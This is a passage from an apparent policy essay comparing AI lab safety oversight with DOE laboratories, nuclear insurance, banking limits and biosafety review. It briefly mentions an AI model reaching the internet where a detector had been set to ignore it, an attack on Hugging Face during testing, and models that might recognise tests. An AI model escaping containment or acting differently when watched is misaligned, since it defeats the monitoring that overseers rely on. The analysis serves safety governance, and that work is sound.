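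They considered pricing the risk feasible for pathogens because a laboratory epidemic requires a known series of events, and there is some data on each. Nobody has a comparable list of events for an AI catastrophe, so a price for that risk would be mostly guesswork. It is also unclear how much researchers would respond to a price. Anderson, Epstein and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?* that knowledge about whether liability changes behaviour in the life sciences is limited.

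### Ownership, indemnity and competition

DOE owns its laboratories, pays for their research and covers the public's claims against the contractors that run them after a nuclear accident. An AI lab depends on customers and investors, and competes with other labs for both.

Because DOE funds its laboratories, a contractor can stop work at little cost to itself. Taxpayers paid nearly all the cost of the 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos. An AI lab that pauses bears the cost itself and may lose customers to a company that keeps going. But DOE also indemnifies its contractors, which makes accidents cheaper for them, so it has to encourage caution through contract terms, inspections and fees. When Congress renewed the indemnity in 1988, it also gave DOE the power to fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. An AI lab that copied the contractors' self-assessment without having an owner like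 DOE would have their freedom without these checks.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition is already eroding caution at AI labs. Normalisation of deviance is a sociologist's term for how breaking a safety norm comes to seem normal when nothing bad follows. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen damage to rubber seals on earlier shuttle flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Schedule pressure had also reversed the burden of proof, so engineers who wanted a delay had to show that the launch was unsafe, when others should have had to show that it was safe.

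Barkett and colleagues admit that they can't prove the same drift is happening at AI labs, since companies that revise their safety policies may simply be learning. They suggest checking whether the changes follow new safety findings, which would point to learning, or competitors' moves, which would point to drift. In February 2026, Anthropic cited less careful competitors when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. By this test, that looks more like drift, although the company was open about its reason.

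The Challenger disaster also weakens the case that public ownership would fix safety problems. NASA was a government agency with no investors to satisfy, and its safety standards still slipped. Managers at DOE's weapons sites delayed safety upgrades to meet programme deadlines. A public owner can remove the need to make a profit but may still impose deadlines.

Banks and nuclear utilities are mostly private companies, so their approaches to managing risk don't need a public owner. A supervisor that imposes the same rule on every bank also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

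The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of accidents at commercial reactors into layers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. A similar scheme for AI would let the government demand better security and more transparency in return for its backing. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and companies might argue over what counts as an "AI incident".

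Farquhar and colleagues' more basic objection was that protecting companies from costs beyond their insurance can encourage them to take too much risk. They also noted that reactor owners don't have to set aside their share of the second layer in advance. This would be a bigger problem for AI because so few companies would share the cost. Dividing $13 billion among roughly 95 US reactors comes to about $140 million per reactor, but six AI labs would each owe more than $2 billion.

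In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout, who works for an AI insurer, estimated that the largest technology companies could pay damages of $20 billion, about the most that private insurance could cover, while many AI start-ups could not. But Trout doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout thought that the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence distort decisions more than an inability to pay for accidents does. Trout therefore wanted the government to require insurance only against catastrophes, ideally from a single insurer that the AI labs would own together. Each company would then have a financial reason to care about the others' safety, as nuclear utilities do.

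Belfield explored a more drastic change, a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out the largest training runs. This would come closest to DOE's arrangement and might reduce commercial competition, but the history of Los Alamos suggests it would still need an outside overseer.

### The number and speed of experiments

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of tests. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of 30,000 agents would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. Committee approval and readiness reviews would be far too slow at that scale, and changes to a nuclear licence would be slower still. Banks have the most relevant experience, because they handle huge numbers of transactions by giving traders limits that computers can check.

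However, biosafety committees approve plans that may each cover hundreds of experiments, and the NIH Guidelines exempt most routine work. OpenAI's agents were doing similar tasks in similar environments, so one good review of the test's design could have covered them all, provided someone asked what would happen if the agents could communicate.

The largest training runs are also few. Belfield wrote that only a few companies could carry them out, once or twice a year, and that each took months. Companies would at first notify the government of these runs, then submit a risk assessment. Eventually they might need approval in advance, as they already do for some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. But approval of training runs alone would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing.

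For work that changes often, Rost praises a method that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical devices containing AI. The manufacturer gets advance approval for a range of changes and for the conditions that would require a new review. An AI lab could use this method to vary the tasks in a test freely, but it would need a new review for any new network connection or shared service. The method is unproven for the kind of models that AI labs train, since the agency had not authorised any generative AI device when Rost wrote.

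*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes letting software approve low-risk studies that follow a template. This could save reviewers a lot of time, but staff at some DOE sites misclassified jobs when they used software to screen hazards. An AI lab would need people to check a random sample of the automatic approvals.

### Accident records and settled physics

Mature industries developed their safety standards over decades, often after accidents, and Barkett and colleagues point out that AI has no such history. They also note that engineers could inspect a space shuttle's seals and measure the damage, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn by trial and error.

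Testing alone can't easily make up for the missing history. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand clean tests, that limit is about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests, and the result would be valid only if the tests resembled real use and the model couldn't recognise them as tests.

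In a laboratory, this difference mainly weakens calculated limits, such as the spacing between plutonium rods, and judgments about which accidents are credible. It weakens the other two models more, because a utility's risk assessment needs failure rates for pumps and generators, and a bank's credit model needs thousands of past defaults. The research model also relies on small first steps, hold points and physical barriers, which need much less data, so the difference favours it over the other two.

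Laboratory records are also worse than the comparison suggests. Farquhar and colleagues described the data on biological laboratories' activities and failure rates as incomplete. The accident at Oak Ridge happened even though the relevant chemistry was well known, because the planners failed to apply it. Some of OpenAI's failures were just as ordinary. For example, staff had set a detector to ignore the environment where a model later reached the internet. A company can fix mistakes like that without a theory of how models think.

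*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on a common belief among safety engineers that people can often foresee and prevent catastrophes if they pay attention to process and learn from near misses. AI labs could collect near misses much faster than physical laboratories because agents leave detailed records and staff can repeat experiments easily. Hatz describes a proposal that developers decide in advance which events they must report, which would make awkward events harder to dismiss afterwards.

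Barkett and colleagues also want AI labs to imagine, before deploying a model, that it has failed badly, and to work out which decisions could have led to the failure. Each new model would need its own evidence of safety, even if the previous model had a good record. NASA had plenty of near misses to learn from before Challenger, but it treated every damaged seal that held as a reason to fly again.
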